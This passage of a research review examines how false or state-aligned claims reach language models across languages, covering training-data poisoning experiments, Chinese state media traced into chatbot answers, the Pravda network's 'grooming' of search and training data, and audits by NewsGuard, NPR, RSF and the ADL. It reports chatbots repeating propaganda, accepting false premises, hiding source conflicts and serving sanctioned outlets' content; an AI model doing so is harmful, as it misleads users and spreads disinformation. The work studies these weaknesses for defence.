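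Model size alone can't explain the rest, because the larger model that Gaber and colleagues trained was nearly as big as Llama 3 8B. Further training alone is also an unlikely cause, since Oji and colleagues used it too, although their model was much smaller and had to learn Persian during the experiment.

The cause of the gap is still conjecture, but the order of learning is a good candidate. Finished models seem to recall facts through a mechanism centred on English and then translate the answer, as *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found. If a finished model also uses this mechanism when it learns something new, learning a false claim in Hausa could change the parts of the model it uses for English questions. A model trained from scratch has to learn the facts while it is still developing such a mechanism. Studies that further trained existing models on Chinese state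 news also found some spillover into other languages, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

The editing results suggest that order isn't the whole explanation. Verma and colleagues used a slightly later version of the same Llama model, which had also learned its languages before the facts changed, yet their edits worked much less often in Chinese than in German. They changed only a few layers and replaced facts the model may already have known, whereas the false news mostly added details to stories new to the model.

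The real English articles are another possible explanation. Gaber and colleagues found that including the same documents in two copies of English did not help a model share invented facts between the copies. But those documents were not about the invented facts, whereas the English articles covered the same events as the false news. The English practice questions may also have helped, since post-training can improve recall in other languages. Lu and Koehn did not vary either condition.

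Researchers could separate the explanations by training a finished model on invented events described only in Hausa, with no English articles or practice questions about them. If the model still repeated the claims in English, the order of learning would be the more likely cause. A false story would then probably spread further when a developer updates an existing model with recent web text than when it appears early in pretraining. If the claims stayed in Hausa, the malaria story would be unlikely to reach English through training until someone wrote about it in English.

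## Chinese state media traced from training text to chatbot answers

Lu and Koehn made up their false news for an experiment, but models can also learn from persuasive text that governments publish, even if nobody planned that. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state media from training text to the answers of commercial chatbots. The paper combines six studies, none of which could prove the link alone. The studies mostly measure whether answers favour a government, not whether they repeat false claims.

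### State scripts in training text

The researchers started with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. The first has about 531,000 articles that both party and commercial newspapers printed from 2012 to 2022. An earlier study had identified these articles as following scripts from the central government. The second has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

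They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training collection derived from Common Crawl. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cutoff. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

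Of the 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among pages that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term.

Most matching pages reproduce only parts of a state article, and some probably just contain official phrases that are common across the Chinese internet, so the 1.64% figure is not the share of pages that are propaganda articles. Only 12.2% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site in China. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's and a machinery manufacturer's. An audit that counts state media by publisher, like the one by Li and colleagues, would miss most of this text. In a small language such as Uyghur, state wording could therefore be even more common than a count by publisher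 suggests.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio is probably too high, because CulturaX removes duplicates and may have kept another site's copy of a Wikipedia article instead of the original. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way they had searched for the state's, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

### Phrases that chatbots complete from memory

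Companies keep the training text of commercial models secret, so in the second study the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state articles and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters had to change to turn the continuation into the real ending.

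The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. For example, one model exactly completed a state phrase consisting of a string of party slogans about Xi Jinping Thought.

A model could also complete a slogan correctly because hardly anything else can follow its opening words. To test this, Waight and colleagues searched a 5% sample of CulturaX for every ending that followed each opening. The state phrases were harder to guess than the others, since only 6% of them had a single ending, compared with 44% of the other phrases, many of which are copyright notices and disclaimers.

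The researchers think models memorised the state phrases because the state repeats them so often, but their own counts don't fit this well. In the same sample, the openings of the state phrases typically appeared 89 times, while those of the other phrases typically appeared 3,469 times. One possible reason for the mismatch is that AI companies filter out disclaimers before training but keep political text.

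Memorised slogans are weak evidence that a model trained on the state articles themselves, since many other pages contain the same slogans. Waight and colleagues report that models could also reproduce some three-sentence passages chosen at random from articles that many newspapers had printed. This is better evidence of training on the articles, but it doesn't show that the training affected the models' answers.

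### Further training on scripted news

For the third study, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three copies on different Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that shared little or no wording with the state articles

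Each copy received up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens. The researchers then trained each copy to follow instructions, mostly in English, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model given only the instruction training, and chose the answer more favourable to China. A copy's score is the percentage of comparisons in which its answer was chosen, so 50% would mean no difference.

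After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news (at most about 3.3 million tokens), the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. The table summarises two of the answers after all 64,000 examples.

| Text used for further training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
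|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes | Yes, in a multi-party system |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but the government may influence the results |
| Scripted news | No, it is a people's democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The score counts how often an answer is more favourable, so a slightly warmer answer counts the same as a reversal from "autocracy" to "democracy". The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

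This experiment shows that scripted news can cause a slant, but the effect might be smaller in a commercial model. The Chinese text came late in training, when text has more influence, and the model had seen little earlier Chinese text to offset it. A peer reviewer similarly objected that commercial models learn from far more varied data. Waight and colleagues accept that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. They repeated it with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

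Translating the instruction training data into Chinese made the effect smaller. Developers have few training examples in smaller languages, so if the result holds more widely, post-training would do less to soften a slant in Uyghur than in Chinese. Nobody tested this.

### Which languages the slant reached

The researchers also asked the 144 questions about China in seven other languages, using the model trained on scripted news. The slant was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text, followed by traditional Chinese, then Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. The last three rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese.

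English answers also became more favourable, but less so than Chinese ones. Waight and colleagues describe Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese as less affected; they plot these results but give no figures in the text. Two other versions of the experiment, one with Llama 3.1 and one that adjusted fewer numbers in Llama 2, showed similar spillover.

Traditional Chinese is largely Chinese written with different characters, so Japanese is more informative about spread between languages. Japanese grammar is very different from Chinese grammar, but the two languages share many characters, often with related meanings. This fits Gaber and colleagues' finding that separate tokens can stop facts from spreading between languages.

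Vietnamese helps separate the effect of script from that of vocabulary. It has borrowed many words from Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet, so a model can't recognise those words by their Chinese characters. If borrowed vocabulary alone carried the slant, the Vietnamese results should have been closer to the Japanese ones. Shared script is the best explanation for the order of the languages, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Llama 2 may be worse at Vietnamese, and the researchers did not vary the tokens while keeping the language the same.

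A government that wants to influence English answers would find these results less encouraging than the 80% figure suggests, because the same documents mainly affected answers to questions asked in Chinese.

### Asking commercial chatbots in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from the same state text, their answers should favour China's government more when the question is in Chinese. The fourth study tested this by putting the same political questions to chatbots in both languages, such as whether China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp" and whether various leaders are dictators.

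Nine assistants who knew Chinese politics compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. Both answers were in the same language after translation, so the assistants could not tell which one had come from a question asked in Chinese. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, compared with 52.8% on 191 questions about other countries.

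The assistants often agreed with one another about individual questions, even though the second figure looks like random guessing. Some answers were more favourable in Chinese and others in English, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. Language therefore affected answers about other countries too, but not in a consistent direction.

The researchers then used language models as judges to compare answers to 828 questions about six countries. The table shows the results for China.

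| Model | More favourable when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, with figures from 53.5% to 77.8%. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

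Researchers' questions can be artificial, so the fifth study used ones that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It took 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

WildChat also gives some idea of when people might encounter the slant. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of its Chinese conversations are about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, users asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, in 46 and asked for information or an opinion in 29. A slanted answer could therefore end up in text that other people read without knowing a chatbot wrote it. But WildChat's users chose to take part and may not be typical.

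### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Denmark. Four models answered about 134 questions on each country's politics, in English and in the country's main language. The researchers compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

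For countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than English answers did. For the freest countries, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the national-language answers were more critical.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, so the researchers ran several checks. The relationship held with five other measures of media freedom and censorship, though it was weaker for governments' technical capacity to censor. It also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. It mostly disappeared when the researchers asked the models about the United States or China instead of the country itself. Differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders than for those about countries and institutions, especially in the Claude models,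 which tend to avoid judging politicians.

The amount of text in a language doesn't seem to explain the result on its own. The group with the least press freedom includes Turkmen and Tajik, which have little text online, but also Vietnamese and Turkish, which have a lot. Turkmen fits the proposed mechanism well because an unusually large share of its web text comes from state media.

The study can't show what happens in languages with the least text, because the researchers left out those that GPT-4o translated poorly. Neither Hausa nor Uyghur was among the 37 languages studied.

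### Results on newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Peer review took almost a year and a half, and companies had essentially retired those models by the time the paper appeared, the researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. They therefore repeated the tests of memorised phrases, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the 37-country study on models current in spring 2026.

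*Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine of these models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its national language still tended to favour its government compared with answers in English. With China added as a 38th country, the researchers report a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every model also still favoured China's leaders and institutions more when asked in Chinese.

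The newer models completed far more of the state phrases than the older ones. They also completed more of the ordinary web phrases, so the increase may only show that newer models memorise more text of every kind.

Unlike the original, the replication leaves out every question that a model refused to answer in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions in the 37-country study, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. If DeepSeek's model mostly refuses the questions on which its answers would differ most between languages, its remaining answers understate that difference.

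A small gap between languages doesn't mean a model is neutral. *Cross-Model Audit*, another page from the project, notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a small gap because it favours China in both languages. An earlier DeepSeek model, R1, answered 99% of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did. For models from Chinese companies, direct control by the developer is a more obvious explanation than state text in a web crawl.

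A developer could close the gap by internally translating every question into English. Waight and colleagues point out that this would only hide the problem, since state text could still influence the answers.

### Other explanations

Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China than English speakers do, even without prompting from the state. The training experiment partly supports this, since even ordinary Chinese web pages made the answers more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than other news on similar topics, so the state's wording seems to add to the effect. The 37-country study is also evidence against a purely patriotic explanation. If people everywhere wrote fondly about their own country, answers in the languages of free countries such as Denmark and Estonia should also be more favourable than English ones, but on average they are not.

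Neither result rules out differences of opinion. People in countries with little press freedom may support their governments more, or may be afraid to criticise them in public. Censorship also removes criticism from ordinary web pages, so the state influenced the experiment's comparison text too. A better comparison would be Chinese news from Taiwan, converted to simplified characters. If training on this text made the model more critical of China's government, the language itself could not be causing the slant.

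A chatbot might also infer from a question in Chinese that the user is Chinese, and adjust its answer to match what it has learned about Chinese opinion. None of the audits can distinguish this from an effect of the Chinese-language training text.

Translation could create a difference that was not in the original answers, so the researchers had each pair judged in both languages. They also used the same procedure for questions about other countries, where GPT-3.5's Chinese answers had no overall advantage. A harder problem, which questions about Britain would not reveal, is that political words don't have exactly the same meaning in every language. Chinese officials use the word for "democracy" to describe one-party rule, so asking in Chinese whether China is a democracy may not be quite the same as asking in English.

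Using language models as judges is a smaller concern. Human judges found a gap of about the same size for GPT-3.5, although on a different set of questions. Correcting the model judges' results with a sample of human decisions changed them little, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus rated the Claude models' answers similarly.

Together, the studies make it likely that state control of the media contributes to the slant. They don't show how much of the gap it explains, or how much comes from scripts rather than censorship. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence language models.

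### Where state text should have the most influence

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of a particular kind of text, repeats its main ideas in consistent wording, and publishes in a language that is rare in training text and used mainly in one country.

China's state media clearly meet the first two conditions. They only partly meet the third because, although about 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, Chinese is one of the largest languages online. Uyghur would be a better test because there is little text in it, state outlets produce a large share of that text, and most Uyghur speakers live in China. Hausa is also rare in training text, but people speak it in several countries, so no single government can dominate its text.

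The researchers tested part of the third condition with childhood vaccination schedules, which health ministries publish in standard wording. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for a particular dose. They then asked three models, in each country's main language, for that age.

The models mostly gave the age recommended in the United States, whatever the language. GPT-4 did so for 77.8% of the doses, GPT-4o for 68.8% and Claude 3 Opus for 64.8%. Many countries recommend the same age, so the researchers looked separately at the 487 recommendations that differ. GPT-4o gave the local age an estimated 8% of the time for a country home to 60% of its language's speakers, and nearly 17% of the time for a country home to 98%.

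Being almost the only country that uses a language therefore roughly doubled a country's influence on the answer. Even for these countries, GPT-4o gave a different age about five times out of six. The test did not separately vary how rare a language is in training text, so the effect of rarity is still a hypothesis.

### Slant and specific claims

Of the tests in this research, the vaccine test is the most similar to the malaria story, because each answer is either right or wrong. The six main studies instead measure tone, which doesn't show whether an answer is accurate. An answer can favour a government without saying anything false, for instance by listing its achievements and leaving out its failures, and an unfavourable answer can be false.

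A model can probably pick up a tone more easily than a claim. Thousands of articles about harvests, summits and railways can make a model more favourable to the government, even if no two report the same event. To learn that a ministry has withdrawn a malaria drug, the model needs documents about that withdrawal. The 6,400 examples of scripted news all had a similar slant, so they are weak evidence of how many documents a publisher would need to plant one false story.

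The difference also affects how well each can spread to other languages. A model can be more positive about China when asked in Japanese without matching any particular name or date, but it would have to match such details to repeat the malaria story.

Still, a slant could affect how a model treats a false story. If Nigeria's health ministry denied having withdrawn the drug, a model that had learned to trust the ministry might give the denial more weight. That would help correct this story, but if the deaths were real, it would help hide them.

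## Chatbots that search the web: sources and false claims in several languages

A chatbot with web search can repeat a Hausa claim in English without having learned it in training. If the search returns a Hausa page containing the claim, the model needs only enough Hausa to summarise the page in English. In the ECLeKTic test, which covered 12 larger languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash could nearly always convey a fact in another language when it was given the relevant passage.

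Corrections can cross languages in the same way. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, gives an example in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The only text debunking one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarised it for him.

The malaria story can reach an English answer by this route only if the search finds the Hausa page and the model relies on it over any other pages it receives. Audits of public chatbots test both steps at once. Researchers can study the second step alone by choosing the pages the model receives.

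### When two pages disagree

A search might return both the false Hausa story and an English statement from the health ministry that the drug is still in use. A careful journalist would report that the sources disagree, but Östling and Kurfalı (2026) found in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* that models hardly ever mention such conflicts.

The researchers took up to 34 English news articles, about 25,000 words in total, and translated them into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish with Google Translate. They then added a made-up sentence to each of two articles. In one example, one sentence calls John Delcroft the original lead vocalist of the band Cinderfax, and the other says it was John Ashwren. One of these two articles might be in English and the other in Chinese, with the remaining articles in a random mixture of both languages. The model received all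 the articles and had to name the band's original singer. The researchers then swapped the languages of the two key articles and asked again. If a model names whichever singer appears in the English article both times, its answer depends on the language of the articles.

Each of the 12 models answered 4,500 questions at each length of text. Of these, 2,400 involved conflicting sentences in two languages, for a total of 28,800 such conflicts per length across all models.

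| Total length of the articles | Model gave one name | Model gave both names | Model gave neither name |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 words | 98.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| About 25,000 words | 84.7% | 0.1% | 15.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 of its short cases.

The test made it hard for models to do well. Östling and Kurfalı told them to answer with only the full name, which left no room for a caveat. Without that instruction, models mentioned the conflict more often but still missed it in a large majority of cases. Östling and Kurfalı also ran the models at the lowest reasoning settings, so a chatbot that reasons at length before answering may do better than these figures suggest. In earlier work they cite, strong models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them.

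When language did decide the answer, models strongly avoided Russian. In the long texts, the estimates imply that models chose English over Russian about 7 to 38 times as often as the reverse. Models also tended to prefer Chinese in the long texts, but much less in the short ones. The cause is unclear. Weak Russian can't be the whole explanation, because models had no comparable trouble finding the answer when every article was in Russian. An unfamiliar script can't fully explain it either, since Chinese did well, nor can the amount of training text, since models often preferred Turkish to English.

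Several models also favoured the article in the language of the question, and Ki and colleagues found the same. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the Russian sentence almost only when the question was in Russian.

Östling and Kurfalı conclude that language decided fewer than 10% of cases, but their counts imply a larger share. The highest count was for English and Russian in GPT-5-mini, where language decided 97 comparisons, 93 of them in favour of English. Östling and Kurfalı divide 97 by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten language pairs together, but each pair has only 120. Language therefore decided 81% of the comparisons between English and Russian in that model. The share was lower for every other pair.

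If the results of this test also hold for Hausa, an English speaker who asks about the malaria drug will probably get the ministry's denial, while a Hausa speaker may get the false story from the same set of pages.

### When governments supply the pages

Li and colleagues tested what happens when every page given to a model comes from state media. They asked 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in the languages of the countries that claim them. For each question, they gave the model the most similar articles from their state media collection, and the model had to choose which claimant the territory belongs to. They tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B.

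Some runs used articles in English, which governments mostly publish for foreigners, and others used articles in the country's own language. The researchers also varied which countries' outlets the articles came from. A question in Russian might come with articles from Russian outlets only, or from all the countries that claim the territory.

Bias was measured by comparing how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory and in the languages of the other claimants. If the answers agree 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the bias is 100%, because the first rate is 100% higher. The bias of Llama and Command-R exceeded 100% when they received only English articles from the country whose language the question was in. Articles in that country's own language produced less bias, so a government's English pages affected answers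 in Russian or Arabic more than its Russian or Arabic pages did.

Li and colleagues suspect that English articles make the government's case more forcefully because they are written for foreigners, and that models accept a claim more readily when it is in English. They did not separate the two effects. Giving models the same articles in both languages would separate them.

Mixing articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages and less biased in every model. It also lowered agreement with Wikipedia the most. Overall, state media reduced that agreement in 8 of 16 settings, left it unchanged in 6 and increased it in 2. Wikipedia articles increased it in 7 of 8 settings, but this comparison favours Wikipedia because it also supplied the correct answers.

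A real search engine would rarely return only state media, so the largest effects probably overstate what users see. But the supply of state media articles can be very uneven, especially in English. For a case study of the war in Ukraine, Li and colleagues used 215,984 English articles from Russian state outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The gap was much smaller in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 articles in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian. In English, Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it. A search that relied on English state media would mostly find the Russian version.

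### The Pravda network

Many audits of public chatbots concern the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The network started in April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By March 2025, NewsGuard had counted 150 sites covering 49 countries in dozens of languages (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). It had also traced 207 false claims to the network. Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile, reports that about 40 of the sites target Ukraine, 70 Europe and 30 other regions, including Africa and Asia. The rest cover particular topics.

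The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes more than 10,000 articles a day, or over 3.6 million a year. It considered this an underestimate because its sample left out some of the most active sites. The estimate appears in The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian opinion site, which also reports that the network publishes in at least 46 languages. Counts of the network's sites differ, but Alena Radina, a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, cites a figure of about 182 domains in 74 countries in UTS (2025).

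The network's articles also reach readers through more trusted sites. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources, which can hide the fact that material came from sanctioned outlets such as RT. The lab also found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The chatbots didn't mention the network's links to Russia, even though the sources they listed included reports documenting those links.

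Pravda translates its stories into dozens of languages, so a chatbot that repeats a Pravda claim in Finnish may have found it on a Finnish page. Audits that test Pravda claims in several languages therefore can't show that the model transferred a claim from one language to another unless they also check which pages the chatbot used.

Repetition could also help the network. Östling and Kurfalı cite research by Schuster and colleagues in which models sometimes followed a claim repeated by unreliable sources instead of one from a credible source. If a search returns five Pravda sites with the same story, a model may treat them as five separate reports.

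### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a Russian fake news network and published the results in March 2025. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and reached no clear conclusion in 18.2%. NewsGuard called the network's strategy "grooming", meaning that it publishes false claims so that AI companies will train on them or chatbots will find them in a search.

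NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025), an audit published a month earlier, tested the ten chatbots on false news claims in seven languages.

| Language of the question | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55.0% |
| Chinese | 51.3% |
| Spanish | 48.0% |
| German | 43.3% |
| English | 43.0% |
| Italian | 38.7% |
| French | 34.3% |

NewsGuard says the results differ because chatbots rely on whatever sources are most available in each language, which in Russian and Chinese are often state media. This fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that answers favour a government more in the languages of countries with little press freedom. But NewsGuard did not test this explanation, which can't account for the other differences. Chatbots did better in French than in English by about as much as they did worse in Chinese, and their results in Spanish were the third worst, although most Spanish-speaking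 countries have many independent outlets.

Some of the gaps may be due to chance. Every figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 300, which suggests 300 answers per language. With that many, a gap of less than about eight points could easily be random, but the gap between Russian and English is larger. NewsGuard's audits from this period also tracked how often chatbots declined to answer. The published failure rates don't separate refusals from false answers, so some of the failures in Russian may have been refusals.

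The ten chatbots that NewsGuard tested in August 2025 no longer refused to answer any questions, and their rate of false claims had nearly doubled in a year to more than a third. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard links both changes to web search. Search let the chatbots answer questions about breaking news, but some of their information came from unreliable sites, including Russian imitations of established publications. NewsGuard lists a false-claim rate of just over 28% for 11 AI tools in January 2026.

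The developer's country matters too. In a July 2025 NewsGuard audit, five Chinese models failed to give accurate information in 60% of their answers to English and Mandarin questions about false claims promoted by Beijing.

Sadeghi, Maitland and Lee (2025) of NewsGuard counted 18 false claims in a campaign against Armenia's government. The claims, about corruption, sex scandals and other misconduct, spread in eight languages and gained 45 million views. Chatbots repeated some of them.

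### Manipulation or missing information

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a much more reassuring result. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts about Pravda claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran every prompt on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. They wrote all the prompts in English because they regard it as the network's main language.

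Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Matched to details in Pravda stories that few others had covered | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| About well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

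Chatbots cited the Pravda network only when a question was so specific that hardly anyone else had written about the subject. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these citations to data voids rather than grooming because, they reason, successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for every kind of prompt. An ordinary user would have to ask an unusually specific question about a neglected topic to see a Pravda link, and even then the chatbot would usually express some doubt.

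These doubts were often weak. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting the false claim, only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third treated Pravda as one side in conflicting reports.

Data voids explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Only 4 of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, based on the published percentages, whereas nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Most of the false answers must therefore have had another cause, such as training, another website or a tendency to accept whatever the user suggests. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots are unlikely to have invented the false answers, because several made the same mistakes. But the prompts described the false claims, so two chatbots could each have accepted the same claim without any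 source.

### Why the two audits disagree

Differences in method could explain much of the gap between 33.5% and 5%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, including less popular ones such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunked claims separately, so the last objection depends on individual answers, which outsiders can't check.

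Publicity may also have changed the results. Once NewsGuard had written about a false claim and other media had covered its report, the claim was no longer in a data void. When Radina tried two of NewsGuard's prompts in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. This was only a quick check, but the result would be expected if journalists had filled the void.

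The two sides agree more than they seem to. In her Lawfare essay, Sadeghi of NewsGuard also describes data voids as the weakness that propagandists exploit. A network can flood the web in many languages and still succeed only where nobody else has covered the topic. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would focus on neglected topics, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind. That is evidence about the network's intentions, but it makes no difference to a user who asks about a topic that only Pravda has covered.

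Neither audit can show whether grooming works through training. NewsGuard's method can detect that a chatbot repeats a claim, but not where the chatbot got it, because the network mostly republishes claims that also appear elsewhere. The method used by Alyukov and colleagues is better at identifying sources because links show which pages a chatbot found in a search. Claims learned in training leave no links, so to detect them researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search switched off, preferably before and after a company trains a new model.

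The wording of the question also affects which sources a chatbot uses. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. To get local results, they connected through countries where people speak those languages. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Almost 18% of the answers cited Russian state media or sites linked to the Russian state. Odessa Journal reports that the share was just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for deliberately manipulative ones. ISD also found that these citations were more common on topics with little reliable information.

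The 18% can't be compared with NewsGuard's failure rates because it covers citations, not false claims. For example, an answer about Russia's position in peace talks may cite a Russian ministry for good reason.

All of these audits used languages with a lot of text and many independent publishers. If data voids are the main cause, we would expect chatbots to cite networks like Pravda more often in languages with less text, because more topics in those languages have no reliable coverage. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in English and Hausa and comparing the sources.

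### Audits from the second half of 2026

Newer chatbots seem fairly good at correcting well-known propaganda in English. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude on 15 false claims that had spread since December 2025 and served the interests of Russia, China or Iran. For each claim, the testers asked a neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. All six chatbots corrected the false premise of that question. On average, the chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time.

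NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it was right at the start, examined the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the correct conclusion. It counted all other answers as failures, including those that mixed false and useful information. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which a pro-Russian video had impersonated. The answer mentioned in its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation.

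NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, a comparison most audits leave out. It checked how often a chatbot left a false claim completely unchallenged, and how often the only relevant links on the first page of search results repeated the claim uncritically. Chatbots did better than search engines by this measure. The AI summaries that search engines show above their links did worse, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Chatbots and search engines mostly linked to state media at similar rates.

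Sources still seemed to matter for at least one chatbot, Claude, which cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. In a separate audit earlier in 2026, NewsGuard found that Claude repeated 15% of pro-Kremlin falsehoods, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. This doesn't prove that those sites caused the mistakes, because on a neglected topic a chatbot would both find more state media and have less information to correct it. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. His research also suggests that models do much better on such questions once fact-checks have entered their training data.

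The NPR test probably makes chatbots look safer than they would be with the malaria story. All 15 claims had spread on both websites and social media, and NewsGuard had already investigated them. Fact-checkers might never notice a false report on one Hausa site. The questions were also all in English.

Results vary widely between chatbots and topics. In another 2026 NewsGuard audit, Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, repeated false claims half the time when asked about state-sponsored disinformation on the war in Iran.

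Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, tested a different weakness in June and August 2026. It asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after finding pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The Insider names the three as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The testers asked for these outlets by name, so the result shows that a chatbot can get around a government's block on a website, but not that it would use the same outlets to answer a neutral question.

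### Hateful claims in Persian

Chatbots also reject hateful claims in users' questions more clearly in some languages than in others. As with the malaria question, the best response is usually to correct the claim rather than refuse to answer. The most detailed recent test is *Lost in Translation*, published in July 2026 by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

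In March 2026, researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran. They asked each question ten times in English and ten times in Persian. They judged that every model rejected antisemitic ideas more clearly in English than in Persian.

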